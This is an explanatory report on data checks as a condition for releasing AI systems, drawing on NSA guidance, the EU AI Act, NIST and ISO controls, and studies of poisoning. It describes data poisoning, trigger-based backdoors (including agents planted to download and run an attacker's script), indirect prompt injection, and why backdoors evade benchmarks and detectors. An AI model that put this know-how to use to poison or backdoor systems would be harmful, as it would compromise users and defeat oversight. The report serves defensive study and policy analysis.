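# Data controls as a condition for releasing AI systems

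## What a data gate is and where data enters an AI system

A data gate is a check on data that a developer has to pass before it may train an AI system, release it, or extend it to new users or tasks. If the data fail the check, the step does not go ahead. Some security agencies, laws and companies now make such checks a condition of release. Their reasoning starts from a difference between AI systems and ordinary software. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, whereas a machine-learning model derives its rules from examples, so that, as NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) points out, anyone who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the system's logic. (The US National Security Agency, or NSA, issued that guidance jointly with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.)

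*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) makes the same point formally by treating a system as a configuration c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e), where k is the code, d a snapshot of the data, f the rules that turn raw data into a form the model can use, θ the model's parameters, p the prompts and e the computing environment. The system's behaviour, B(c), depends on all six. A team can change what the system does by changing d without changing the code, and a release check that covers only code will miss the change.

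### Three routes

Data enters an AI system through training, through retrieval and as input. Different people control each route, and the data can be inspected at a different time in each.

A model learns its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, from training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical training sequence for a chatbot. The developer first pretrains the model on a very large quantity of raw internet text. In post-training, the developer trains it on sample answers that people have written, collects people's comparisons between answers, fits a second model to those preferences, and uses the second model's scores to adjust the first. Control over the data is scattered, since strangers write the web pages, the developer chooses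 and filters them, and the company that later buys access to the model usually sees none of the data. The time to inspect training data is before the training run. Afterwards, the records may still be in storage, but removing their influence from the parameters requires either retraining or an approximate method with weaker guarantees.

Retrieval data are documents or records that a deployed system looks up when it answers a question. A search component finds passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input, an arrangement engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The organisation that runs the system owns this collection and can inspect it before release and at any time afterwards. Deleting a false document normally ends its effect without retraining. However, owning the collection does not give the organisation full control over its content, because every employee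 who can save a file to a shared folder can add to it.

Input data reach the running system from users, uploaded files, web pages and connected tools. Outsiders control much of this data, and nobody can inspect it before release because it has not arrived yet. A developer can, however, examine in advance the controls that will apply to it, such as a filter on uploads or a limit on which web addresses the system may open.

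Retrieval and input share a weakness. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which words are commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

Data can also pass from one route to another. When a developer saves users' conversations and trains the next version on them, input data become training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) draws the routes as a loop, in which a system's actions produce new data that flow back to the start. Under the NSA guidance, operators therefore have to verify a model again each time new data or user feedback go into it, and hold the feedback to the same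 security standard as the original training data.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Data checks have two separate aims. Integrity means that nobody has altered what the system learns or reads. Confidentiality means that the system reveals information only to people who are allowed to see it. The official US definition of data security covers both. Vassilev and colleagues classify breaches of confidentiality under "privacy", whether a model repeats personal details from its training text or an assistant reveals a document from its retrieval store.

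The two aims call for different evidence. Suppose an assistant can search a salary list. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever the file changes, can confirm that the list is exactly the one the payroll office saved, but it doesn't show who can open the list. Even perfect permissions, meanwhile, would not stop a forged travel policy from misleading the employees who are entitled to read it.

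### How data go wrong

Data poisoning means placing material in training or retrieval data to change what the system does. The NSA guidance describes a simple form. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses are on domains that have lapsed. An attacker buys a lapsed domain and puts different pictures at the old addresses, and anyone who then downloads the collection without checking it trains on the attacker's pictures. NIST's glossary limits the term to training data, but Vassilev and colleagues also describe poisoned knowledge bases, where researchers have steered a system's answers with a single planted document.

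A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a particular trigger is present. A chatbot with a backdoor might refuse dangerous requests in every ordinary conversation but comply when a request contains one odd phrase.

Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. For example, an outsider sends an email asking for the latest messages to be forwarded to a certain address, and an assistant that was only meant to summarise the inbox forwards them. NIST calls this indirect injection because the attacker never uses the assistant. In direct injection, the user types the instruction. Injection can leak data, as in the email example, or damage integrity, as when a web page makes the assistant misreport the page's contents.

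Oversharing and drift can happen without an attacker. Oversharing means giving people access to more than their work requires, and an AI assistant then inherits those permissions. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, a guide for organisations that deploy its office assistant Copilot, describes a site containing sensitive personnel documents that somebody has shared with the whole organisation. The error could go unnoticed when people had to navigate to the site themselves. Copilot grants no new access, but it brings up the documents as soon as an employee asks a matching question.

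Data drift occurs when the data a system receives moves away from its training data over time. One of the NSA's examples is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. The model's predictions are then wrong even though every number is genuine and no secret has leaked, so drift does not fit neatly under either aim.

### The six parts of a gate

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that answers employees' questions from its internal files. A demand that the files "be in order first" becomes a data gate only when somebody has settled six things. The table gives all six for a rule about stored training data in the NSA guidance and for a check that the company might write for its own files. The second column of answers refers to a sensitivity label, which is a mark on a file that shows how confidential it is and that software can enforce.

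| Part of the gate | Stored training data (NSA rule) | The company's files (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the check | The database that holds the training data | Every site and folder the assistant can search |
| Evidence | The database's cryptographic certificate | A report of each file's sensitivity label and of who can open it |
| Pass criterion | The certificate is valid | No file with a confidential label is open to the whole company |
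| Who decides | Unspecified; software could apply the rule | The head of security |
| What failure stops | The training run, until an audit has looked for changes in the data | The release |
| Change that forces a new check | Each new training run | A new site in the index, a new group of users, or the passing of a set interval |

The rule does not specify who decides, which does little harm when a program can check whether the criterion is met. The company's files, however, require judgement because their labels are often missing or wrong. In a 2026 opinion piece for Observer, Amelia Williams of the consultancy Trilateral Research divides the work among data owners, who are responsible for accuracy and classification; custodians, who store the data; and users, who apply it. A gate needs someone with the authority to hold up a launch, which none of these roles necessarily carries.

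The pass criterion is harder to write when the evidence is only a sample, as it often is for large collections. Alenezi defines a validation gate as a procedure that accepts or rejects a configuration by estimating, from finite samples, whether it meets every threshold in a specification. The gate is statistically sound at level δ if the probability of accepting a configuration that misses a threshold is at most δ. Suppose the company tolerates oversharing in at most 1 per cent of its files and passes the collection only if a random sample contains no overshared file. With a sample of 299 files, a large collection above the limit has a less than 5 per cent chance of passing, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. The same sample is nearly useless against poisoning, because if an attacker has planted one document among 100,000, the chance that the sample includes it is about 0.3 per cent. Sampling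 suits common, accidental faults, but to guard against a rare planted document, the reviewers have to examine every file or rely on provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since.

Some gates can refer a release to a person instead of approving or blocking it. *AgentAssay* (2026), on testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), defines a deployment gate that sends inconclusive test results to manual review. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate that an IT consulting firm uses for retrieval assistants. This gate also sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. A data gate comes before it, and unresolved privacy findings in the evaluation data can prevent the release tests from running.

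Other so-called data gates lack some of these parts. *Five Fatal Assumptions* (2026), a paper on estimating the size of AI projects, describes a "data readiness" gate that calls for a data inventory, a quality report, representative samples and, if required, a governance sign-off. The list of evidence is thorough, but it sets no standard the evidence must meet, and the gate's stated purpose is to revise the project estimate. A team could submit every item, find that its data are poor, and still proceed with the project.

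*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) counts a release gate's configuration (which tests to run, which thresholds to enforce) as a component of the software supply chain. The configuration therefore needs as much protection as the data, because anyone who can edit a threshold unnoticed can make even a complete gate pass a release it should block.

A pass also goes out of date. In Alenezi's terms, a configuration inside the acceptance region can later fall outside it, even though nobody has changed any component, because the world that supplies its data has changed. The list of changes that require a new check therefore has to include the passing of time.

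### Monitoring and tests of the finished model

Monitoring observes a system in operation and does not stop a release. The NSA guidance recommends watching inputs and outputs and says that, as a rule of thumb, gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This rule works better for crude attacks than for careful ones. For example, a backdoor with a rare trigger does not change the averages until someone uses it. By the time monitoring detects a fault, the system has also been giving people answers affected by it. In a scheme of data gates, monitoring signals when a new check is needed.

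Tests of the finished model can stop a release, but they examine the data only indirectly, through the model's behaviour. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) sets thresholds for a language-model application, including success on at least 80 per cent of tasks and a pass on at least 95 per cent of safety tests. Such thresholds are necessary for other reasons, but a poisoned model can meet them. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) explains that a compromised model can look fully functional if the unknown trigger never occurs in the test set. *SilentCall* (2026) hid tool calls in agent models behind a date trigger and reports that benchmarks missed the backdoor because they average over ordinary use. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists candidates that include tool permissions,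 languages, several turns of conversation and a memory record that does not exist in the test environment.

Better tests are being developed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that often recovers part of a trigger phrase from the parameters without running the suspect model, picking one of the trigger's own tokens (word fragments) as the top candidate out of 49,152. The paper's own counter-attacks show that an attacker who knows which statistic the method measures can suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor. The method also requires a trusted copy of the original model for comparison, much as the audit in *SilentCall* requires a clean model trained with the same recipe as the suspect.

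None of these methods covers the retrieval store. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a matching hash for the model file is no evidence about the documents the system will look up, so each route needs its own check. Data gates can also miss attacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that poisoned samples may be very difficult to detect in a large training corpus, and a supplier who alters a model's parameters directly leaves nothing in the data to find. Developers therefore still need to test the model even when its data has passed.

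### What the company can check before release

The company in the example rents its language model from an outside developer, so it cannot inspect the training data. As the NSA guidance recommends, it can ask the developer for assurances about the data and their sources, and for certification that the data contained no known compromised material. If the company trains the model further on its own past helpdesk answers, it can examine those answers before training.

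Internal files give the company the most to check. Just before release they are a definite set, and the company can establish who can open each file, whether its label is correct and where it came from. Copilot shows users only material they already have permission to view, so Microsoft directs administrators to check the permissions on shared sites before enabling it. The check has to cover everything the assistant can search, which may include more than the shared folders. In an early description, Microsoft said Copilot's index had an organisation-wide part built from text files on shared sites, and that a planned personal part would include emails and documents that mention the user.

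The collection keeps growing after release. In a question session that Sarah_Gilbert (2023) announced on Microsoft's community forum, James Bell of Microsoft said that documents users create enter the index in near real time, while new files on shared sites are added daily. A document that someone writes in the morning can therefore shape an answer that afternoon, well before any quarterly review. Permissions also change after release. Microsoft says oversharing recurs as people create content, join groups and pass on sharing links, so its deployment blueprint includes an operation phase after the pilot and deployment phases.

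Employees' questions, the files they attach and mail from outside the company reach the assistant only once it is in use. The company can test beforehand whether its filters catch a planted instruction and whether the assistant can send anything outside the company, but it has to check the actual inputs as they arrive.

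## What official guidance and law require before release

The company in the example could release its assistant first and repair the data as complaints come in, as developers do with many faults in ordinary software. The case against this depends on four claims: a model's behaviour comes from its data, flaws learned in training are hard to find and remove afterwards, a retrieval system inherits existing access permissions, and compromised data spread to every model built on them. All four are at least partly empirical, so evidence could weaken them.

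### The case for checking data first

It is partly true by definition that a model's behaviour comes from its data, and the EU's AI Act relies on this link. Recital 67, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, explains the Act's data rules and describes high-quality data as vital if a system is to perform safely and as intended and not become a source of unlawful discrimination. Making release conditional on data controls, however, requires the stronger claim that a fault in a small part of the data can change behaviour enough to matter, and only experiments can establish that. In the NSA guidance, the agencies assume that the proportion of poisoned data matters. They suggest adding clean examples to "outnumber" the poisoned ones, and note that this helps only if the poisoned examples are few. It therefore matters a good deal whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share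 of the training data or only a certain number of documents.

The claim that flaws are hard to find and remove after training is empirical and depends on the methods available. There is some support for it so far, since ordinary tests miss some backdoors and the alternatives to retraining are weak. The agencies add that outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones works only during training, so it cannot fix an existing model. But they also write that thorough testing of a trained model can identify security flaws and enable developers to mitigate them. If such tests improve enough, the argument for checking the data first will be weaker. Poisoned documents are also hard to find in a large corpus, so the difficulty of inspecting a finished model is a reason to require data checks only where the data is easier to inspect.

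This argument hardly applies to retrieval data, where deleting a bad document is usually enough. Retrieval data should be checked first because some harm is irreversible, and correcting permissions does not help once an employee has read a colleague's salary. Assistants inherit permissions by design, as Microsoft documents for Copilot, but much of the evidence on how often those permissions are too wide comes from surveys. The agencies advise classifying data by sensitivity and generally giving a system's output the same classification as its input, so an assistant's summary of a confidential file is also confidential. They do not make release depend on the classification, though.

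Flaws in data can spread because developers reuse both datasets and models. The agencies warn that inaccurate material can compromise the models trained on it and any later models built on those. Whether a particular flaw survives a second developer's training has to be tested, and the answer may differ from one flaw to another. If flaws do survive, a single check by the original developer protects every later user, including companies that rent the model and cannot carry out the check themselves. This explains why official texts call for certificates and documents from suppliers as well as for users to inspect their own data.

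Even if all four claims hold, a gate is worthwhile only if the check catches enough faults to justify the delay and expense. The claims address the danger of bad data but not how well anyone can detect it, and the agencies concede that detection has considerable limits.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The guidance is advisory. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. In its press release, NSA (2025) "encouraged" them to adopt the practices. Companies that train large models are not the main audience, although only organisations that train models can carry out some of the strictest recommendations.

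Most of the document lists good practices without attaching a consequence to failure, but a few passages set conditions for proceeding, or come close. The clearest is the certificate check on stored training data, which halts the training run if the database does not pass. To prepare for this check, the organisation is expected to make the database append-only where feasible, so that nobody can overwrite an entry. The agencies also want every lasting change to an item, even the cropping of an image, recorded as a new entry with a note of what changed. The check can then reveal tampering that happened in storage, but not material that was already malicious when it arrived.

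To address that problem, the agencies recommend that an organisation verify "as much as possible" that a dataset is free of malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and that it not store anything suspicious. When it downloads files from a published list, it should compare each file's hash with the one provided by the list's curator and discard any file that does not match. Data that fails either check should be rejected, but only the hash comparison has an exact criterion for passing.

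The rule for suppliers is softer. Organisations should "strongly consider" requiring them to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" limits the certificate's value, since a supplier that has never searched its data can sign it honestly. The agencies ask more of dataset curators, who should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when it was published. If a model's developer offers no assurances, the agencies advise caution before using the model but do not advise against using it.

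Data from the open web are the hardest to secure. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot, leaving other editors no time to correct it. The agencies call this frontrunning and cite an estimate that attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. They also estimate that an attacker could effectively poison one image collection for as little as $60 by using lapsed domains. Collectors can make frontrunning harder by randomising the order of their snapshots or by freezing edits until reviewers have seen them. The agencies caution that a subtle edit can still look valid to a human reviewer and affect what a model learns.

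Web-crawled pages have no trusted curator and no original version to compare with a hash. The agencies therefore recommend that organisations without the resources for due diligence not use web-crawled data "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented". They don't define how much diligence is enough, and they describe lists of trusted domains as ad hoc and insufficient. They favour consensus. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This suits widely copied material, but it would also exclude genuine material that appears in only one place.

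The agencies are firmer about repeating verification when new data enter a model, calling it "necessary", but they are less clear about what it involves. Their overview of an AI system's life cycle classes this stage as model testing, which includes both adversarial tests and validation of data integrity. An operator could plausibly claim to have met the requirement by testing the updated model without validating the data, and the guidance specifies no result that would block the update.

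The agencies make their main concession on foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt. They hold organisations responsible for ensuring that their data contain no malicious or inaccurate material, but acknowledge that filtering out such material is still an active area of research, particularly at web scale, and that prescribing precise methods is currently impractical. They call the work "a best-effort endeavor". Ideally, they say, curators and model developers would attest to their filtering methods and provide test results as evidence that the methods work.

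Nobody yet knows how to prove that a web-scale corpus is clean, so a regulator cannot require that proof. This weakens the case for making release conditional on pretraining data in particular. A regulator can still require a developer to run a filter, keep records and stop when a signature fails verification.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets detailed legal requirements, including some on data, for systems it classes as high-risk. One group, in Annex III, covers uses such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Another, under Annex I, covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under existing EU product law. An assistant that answers employees' questions from internal files would probably fall outside both groups, but a version that ranked job applicants would fall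 under Annex III.

Article 10 contains the main data duties. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, a provider, meaning the organisation that supplies the system under its own name, must develop a high-risk system on data that meet certain quality criteria. The article covers training data, validation data (which developers use to tune a system) and testing data (which they use to evaluate it). For all three, the provider's data governance has to deal with:

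- how it collected the data and where they originated
- preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning
- its assumptions about what the data measure
- whether it has enough suitable data
- biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination
- gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to fill them

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. They must also suit the setting where people will use the system, so records from one country's hospitals may be inadequate for a system intended for hospitals in another country. If a provider builds a high-risk system without training a model, only the testing data must meet these criteria.

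The Commission's plain-language summary of the article omits the qualification and describes datasets that are simply "free of errors". The summary has no legal force, and few large datasets could meet that standard. The legal wording is more realistic and makes clear what a data gate should check, but it leaves the provider and any assessor to judge how much error is acceptable.

Article 10 deals mainly with quality and bias, while Article 15 covers deliberate attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text from before the 2026 amendments. Under that text, the technical solutions for a high-risk system must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and inputs designed to make the model err. Providers of systems that continue to learn after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.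 Neither article mentions the documents that a deployed system retrieves. Article 15 does refer to "confidentiality attacks", but a system can overshare without being attacked.

These duties can stop a release because a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it places a high-risk system on the market. Often the provider itself decides whether the system has passed. Among the Annex III uses, the Act provides for outside assessors only in biometrics. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, accordingly lists only biometric systems from that annex in its codes for authorising assessors. For other uses, outside scrutiny comes mostly after release. The Omnibus allows the Commission's AI Office to order providers of systems it directly supervises to comply, and to impose fines.

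The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the earlier dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Parliament and Council say compliance is more burdensome than expected because of delays to the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply and to the national arrangements for assessing conformity. The missing standards matter for Article 10 because they could define phrases such as "sufficiently representative" in terms an assessor can measure.

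A high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool that a private company releases in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without meeting Article 10. The provision does not specify whether retraining the tool on new data would count as a significant design change, although retraining is the most obvious reason to repeat a data gate's checks.

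A new ban takes effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. It prohibits providers from placing on the EU market any AI system intended to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack adequate safeguards. In their explanation of the ban, Parliament and Council list data cleaning among the possible safeguards, along with refusal training and filters on prompts and outputs. Providers may choose among these measures, provided that they demonstrably prevent the finished system from producing the material or make that sufficiently unlikely.

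General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are already subject to a different duty, and open-source models are not exempt. Providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The Commission's *General FAQ* on this duty says the summary must be public by the day the model reaches the EU market. Providers must use the Commission's template, which calls for descriptions of public and private datasets, the names of web crawlers, the collection period and a list of the top 10 per cent of scraped domains. They must also disclose whether they trained on data from users of their own services.

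If a provider trains the model on more data that the summary needs to reflect, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially change the content. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Those providers may leave gaps where information is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they state and justify them. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

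Publishing the summary is a condition of lawful release, but it only requires disclosure, so a developer that trained on poisoned pages could comply by describing its sources accurately. The Commission designed the summary to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and its value for security is limited. A company choosing a model can learn which large datasets and websites the developer used, but an obscure lapsed domain that an attacker has bought would probably not appear among the top 10 per cent of domains. If a company modifies an existing model so much that it becomes the provider of the modified model, it has to summarise only the data it added, so readers have to consult the original developer's summary for the rest.

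### NIST, ISO and Cloud Security Alliance controls

Federal AI security guidance in the United States has no equivalent of Article 10, but NIST is writing more detailed controls. Its SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and an overlay adapts a selection of those controls to a particular kind of system. NIST opened a project on overlays for AI with a concept paper in August 2025. It has since renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The newest overlay document listed on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), is an outline from January 2026, although NIST last updated the page on 20 October.

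In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to release the first drafts for public comment by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. The first overlay covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. Overlays for generative AI, developers and agents come later, so the outline offers little to a company about to release a language-model assistant.

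One of NIST's two example uses is an employer that uses a model to scan résumés and predict which candidates will succeed, then updates the model after interviews and hires. Strangers supply the input data, some of which later influences training. NIST selects controls by matching the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to entries in SP 800-53, and it assumes that the organisation already has a standard set of security controls. The proposed controls include provenance, integrity checks with an automated response to violations, input validation, and restriction of inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The last control would be difficult to apply to résumés from the public, except as a rule about file formats.

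Recruitment is also a high-risk use under the EU Act, but the Act and the NIST outline address different faults in a recruitment tool. Article 10 of the Act would require the provider to check whether the past applicants in the training data resemble the people the tool will assess, and whether the data are biased against some of them. The NIST outline focuses more on who could have tampered with the data or the model, so a developer could satisfy one without satisfying the other. The outline also doesn't specify what should happen to a release when a control fails, and NIST describes the list of controls as incomplete.

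NIST is separately developing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile was a preliminary draft when NIST scheduled a workshop on it for January 2026. The National Law Review notes that it extends supplier checks to the provenance and integrity of data.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems and includes controls on data acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation. An outside body can audit the organisation and certify that its management system meets the standard. However, the organisation defines its own data-quality requirements and may omit a control if it justifies the omission. The certificate is therefore evidence that the organisation has a process for checking data, but not of the quality of any particular dataset. An organisation that loses its certificate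 can still release a system unless a customer or its own rules forbid this.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, maintains a voluntary catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. Its guide *Data Security within AI Environments* (2025) links the matrix to specific data risks, including poisoning, leakage between media such as text and images, and insecure annotation pipelines. Annotation matters because people who label training examples can alter what a model learns without changing any source documents. As with the ISO standard, a customer can make the matrix a release condition by writing it into a contract.

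All these texts show what authorities and standards bodies demand, but not whether the checks work. Researchers need experiments and measurements of systems in use to find out how much poisoned data the checks catch or how many leaks they prevent. The table compares the demands, with separate rows for the passages of the NSA guidance that come closest to setting conditions for release.

| Instrument | Data covered | Binding or advisory | What failure stops |
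|---|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance: certificate check | Stored training data | Advisory | The training run, until an audit of the database |
| NSA guidance: hash check at download | Files from a published dataset list | Advisory | Use of the file that does not match |
| NSA guidance: supplier certification | Datasets and models from other organisations | Advisory ("strongly consider") | Nothing specified; the buyer decides |
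| NSA guidance: due diligence | Web-crawled data | Advisory | Use of the data |
| NSA guidance: repeat verification | New data and user feedback | Advisory, though described as "necessary" | Nothing specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Placing the system on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Training data, pretrained components and inputs of high-risk systems | Binding from the same dates | Placing the system on the EU market |
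| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Content used to train general-purpose models | Binding since 2 August 2025 | Lawful release without a published summary; the penalty is a fine |
| NIST overlays | Training and input data, starting with predictive AI | Advisory and unfinished | Nothing specified so far |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Data for developing and operating AI systems | Voluntary | Certification of the organisation |
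| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix | Data across the AI life cycle | Voluntary | Nothing, unless a contract requires it |

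## Experiments with poisoned training data

In earlier pretraining experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If attacks require a fixed share, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to plant more documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough, however large the training set.

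### A near-constant number of documents

The team pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to vary the amount of clean data without changing the model's size. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

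The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Researchers can measure this behaviour without first turning the model into a chatbot. The team had the model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger phrase, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

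At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on both, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model.

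The timing also suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Models of different sizes began to produce gibberish after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the larger models had by then processed far more clean text. The models behaved most alike with 500 poisoned documents. With 250, according to the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, the smallest model reacted later than the others and reached a perplexity increase of about 240, while the larger models ended between roughly 400 and 500. The number of documents needed is therefore better described as "near-constant" than as constant.

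In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Attack success rates, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs, were similar whenever the models had processed the same number of poisoned examples. However, when poisoned examples were packed densely into single training batches, the attack took more of them to work. The researchers suspect that it requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text.

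The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages with a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the full set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The amount of clean data also had little effect on an attack that made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. The developer's settings had more effect. In the 1,000-example GPT-3.5 runs, lowering the learning rate (how far each example moves the parameters) raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

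The pretraining experiments tested only a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is far below the size of a frontier model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors persist through realistic post-training. In a simplified version, they trained the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. This cut the attack's success rate to almost zero in Pythia and to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, they knew which behaviour to correct. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted would not know which examples to write.

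### Why no single number is safe

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour. The hidden tool calls in *SilentCall* required more than the language switch did. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, and there was no sign of the backdoor in the training loss, the error figure that developers watch during a run.

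More complicated triggers require more poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers that work only when several strings all appear in a prompt. With nine strings, the model failed to learn the backdoor from 10,000 examples in some runs, and with ten, it failed in most.

Adding clean data can strengthen an attack, although the NSA guidance suggests outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones. In one experiment from *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German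 to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training does not explain the change. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. If every example involves both a number task and the name Michael, the examples don't show which of the two goes with the hidden trait. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out the task, so the model learns to associate the trait with the name.

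The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison in task and format, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. The experiments used small models and mostly artificial traits, so they do not establish that adding clean data usually makes matters worse. But they show that a dataset can pass a check by itself and become dangerous when combined with another, so a gate on fine-tuning data should cover the final mixture as well as each source.

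### A backdoor that persists through post-training

Companies that adapt an existing model need to know whether behaviour planted in pretraining lasts through later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then put every model through three stages of clean post-training, using sample answers, preferences between answers, and rewards for completing command-line tasks.

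The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's server. The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request.

The researchers gave each finished agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and ran each request 32 times. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the runs produced the command. They argue that this is a fair measure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. For agents with 4 billion parameters, the success rate was 92.7 per cent with the file path and 10.5 per cent with the rare string, averaged over three training runs. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9 and 1.8 per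 cent. The rare-string result varied widely between training runs, from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent over 32 attempts.

Two comparisons link the behaviour to the poisoned data. Models trained on clean data never produced the command. Poisoned agents produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts when the same kind of request lacked the rare string.

These success rates come from documents that present the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Poison that imitated chat transcripts had success rates of only 3.2 per cent with the file path and 0.0 per cent with the rare string. The more effective poison is also harder to find when checking the data, because it lacks the recognisable format of a transcript.

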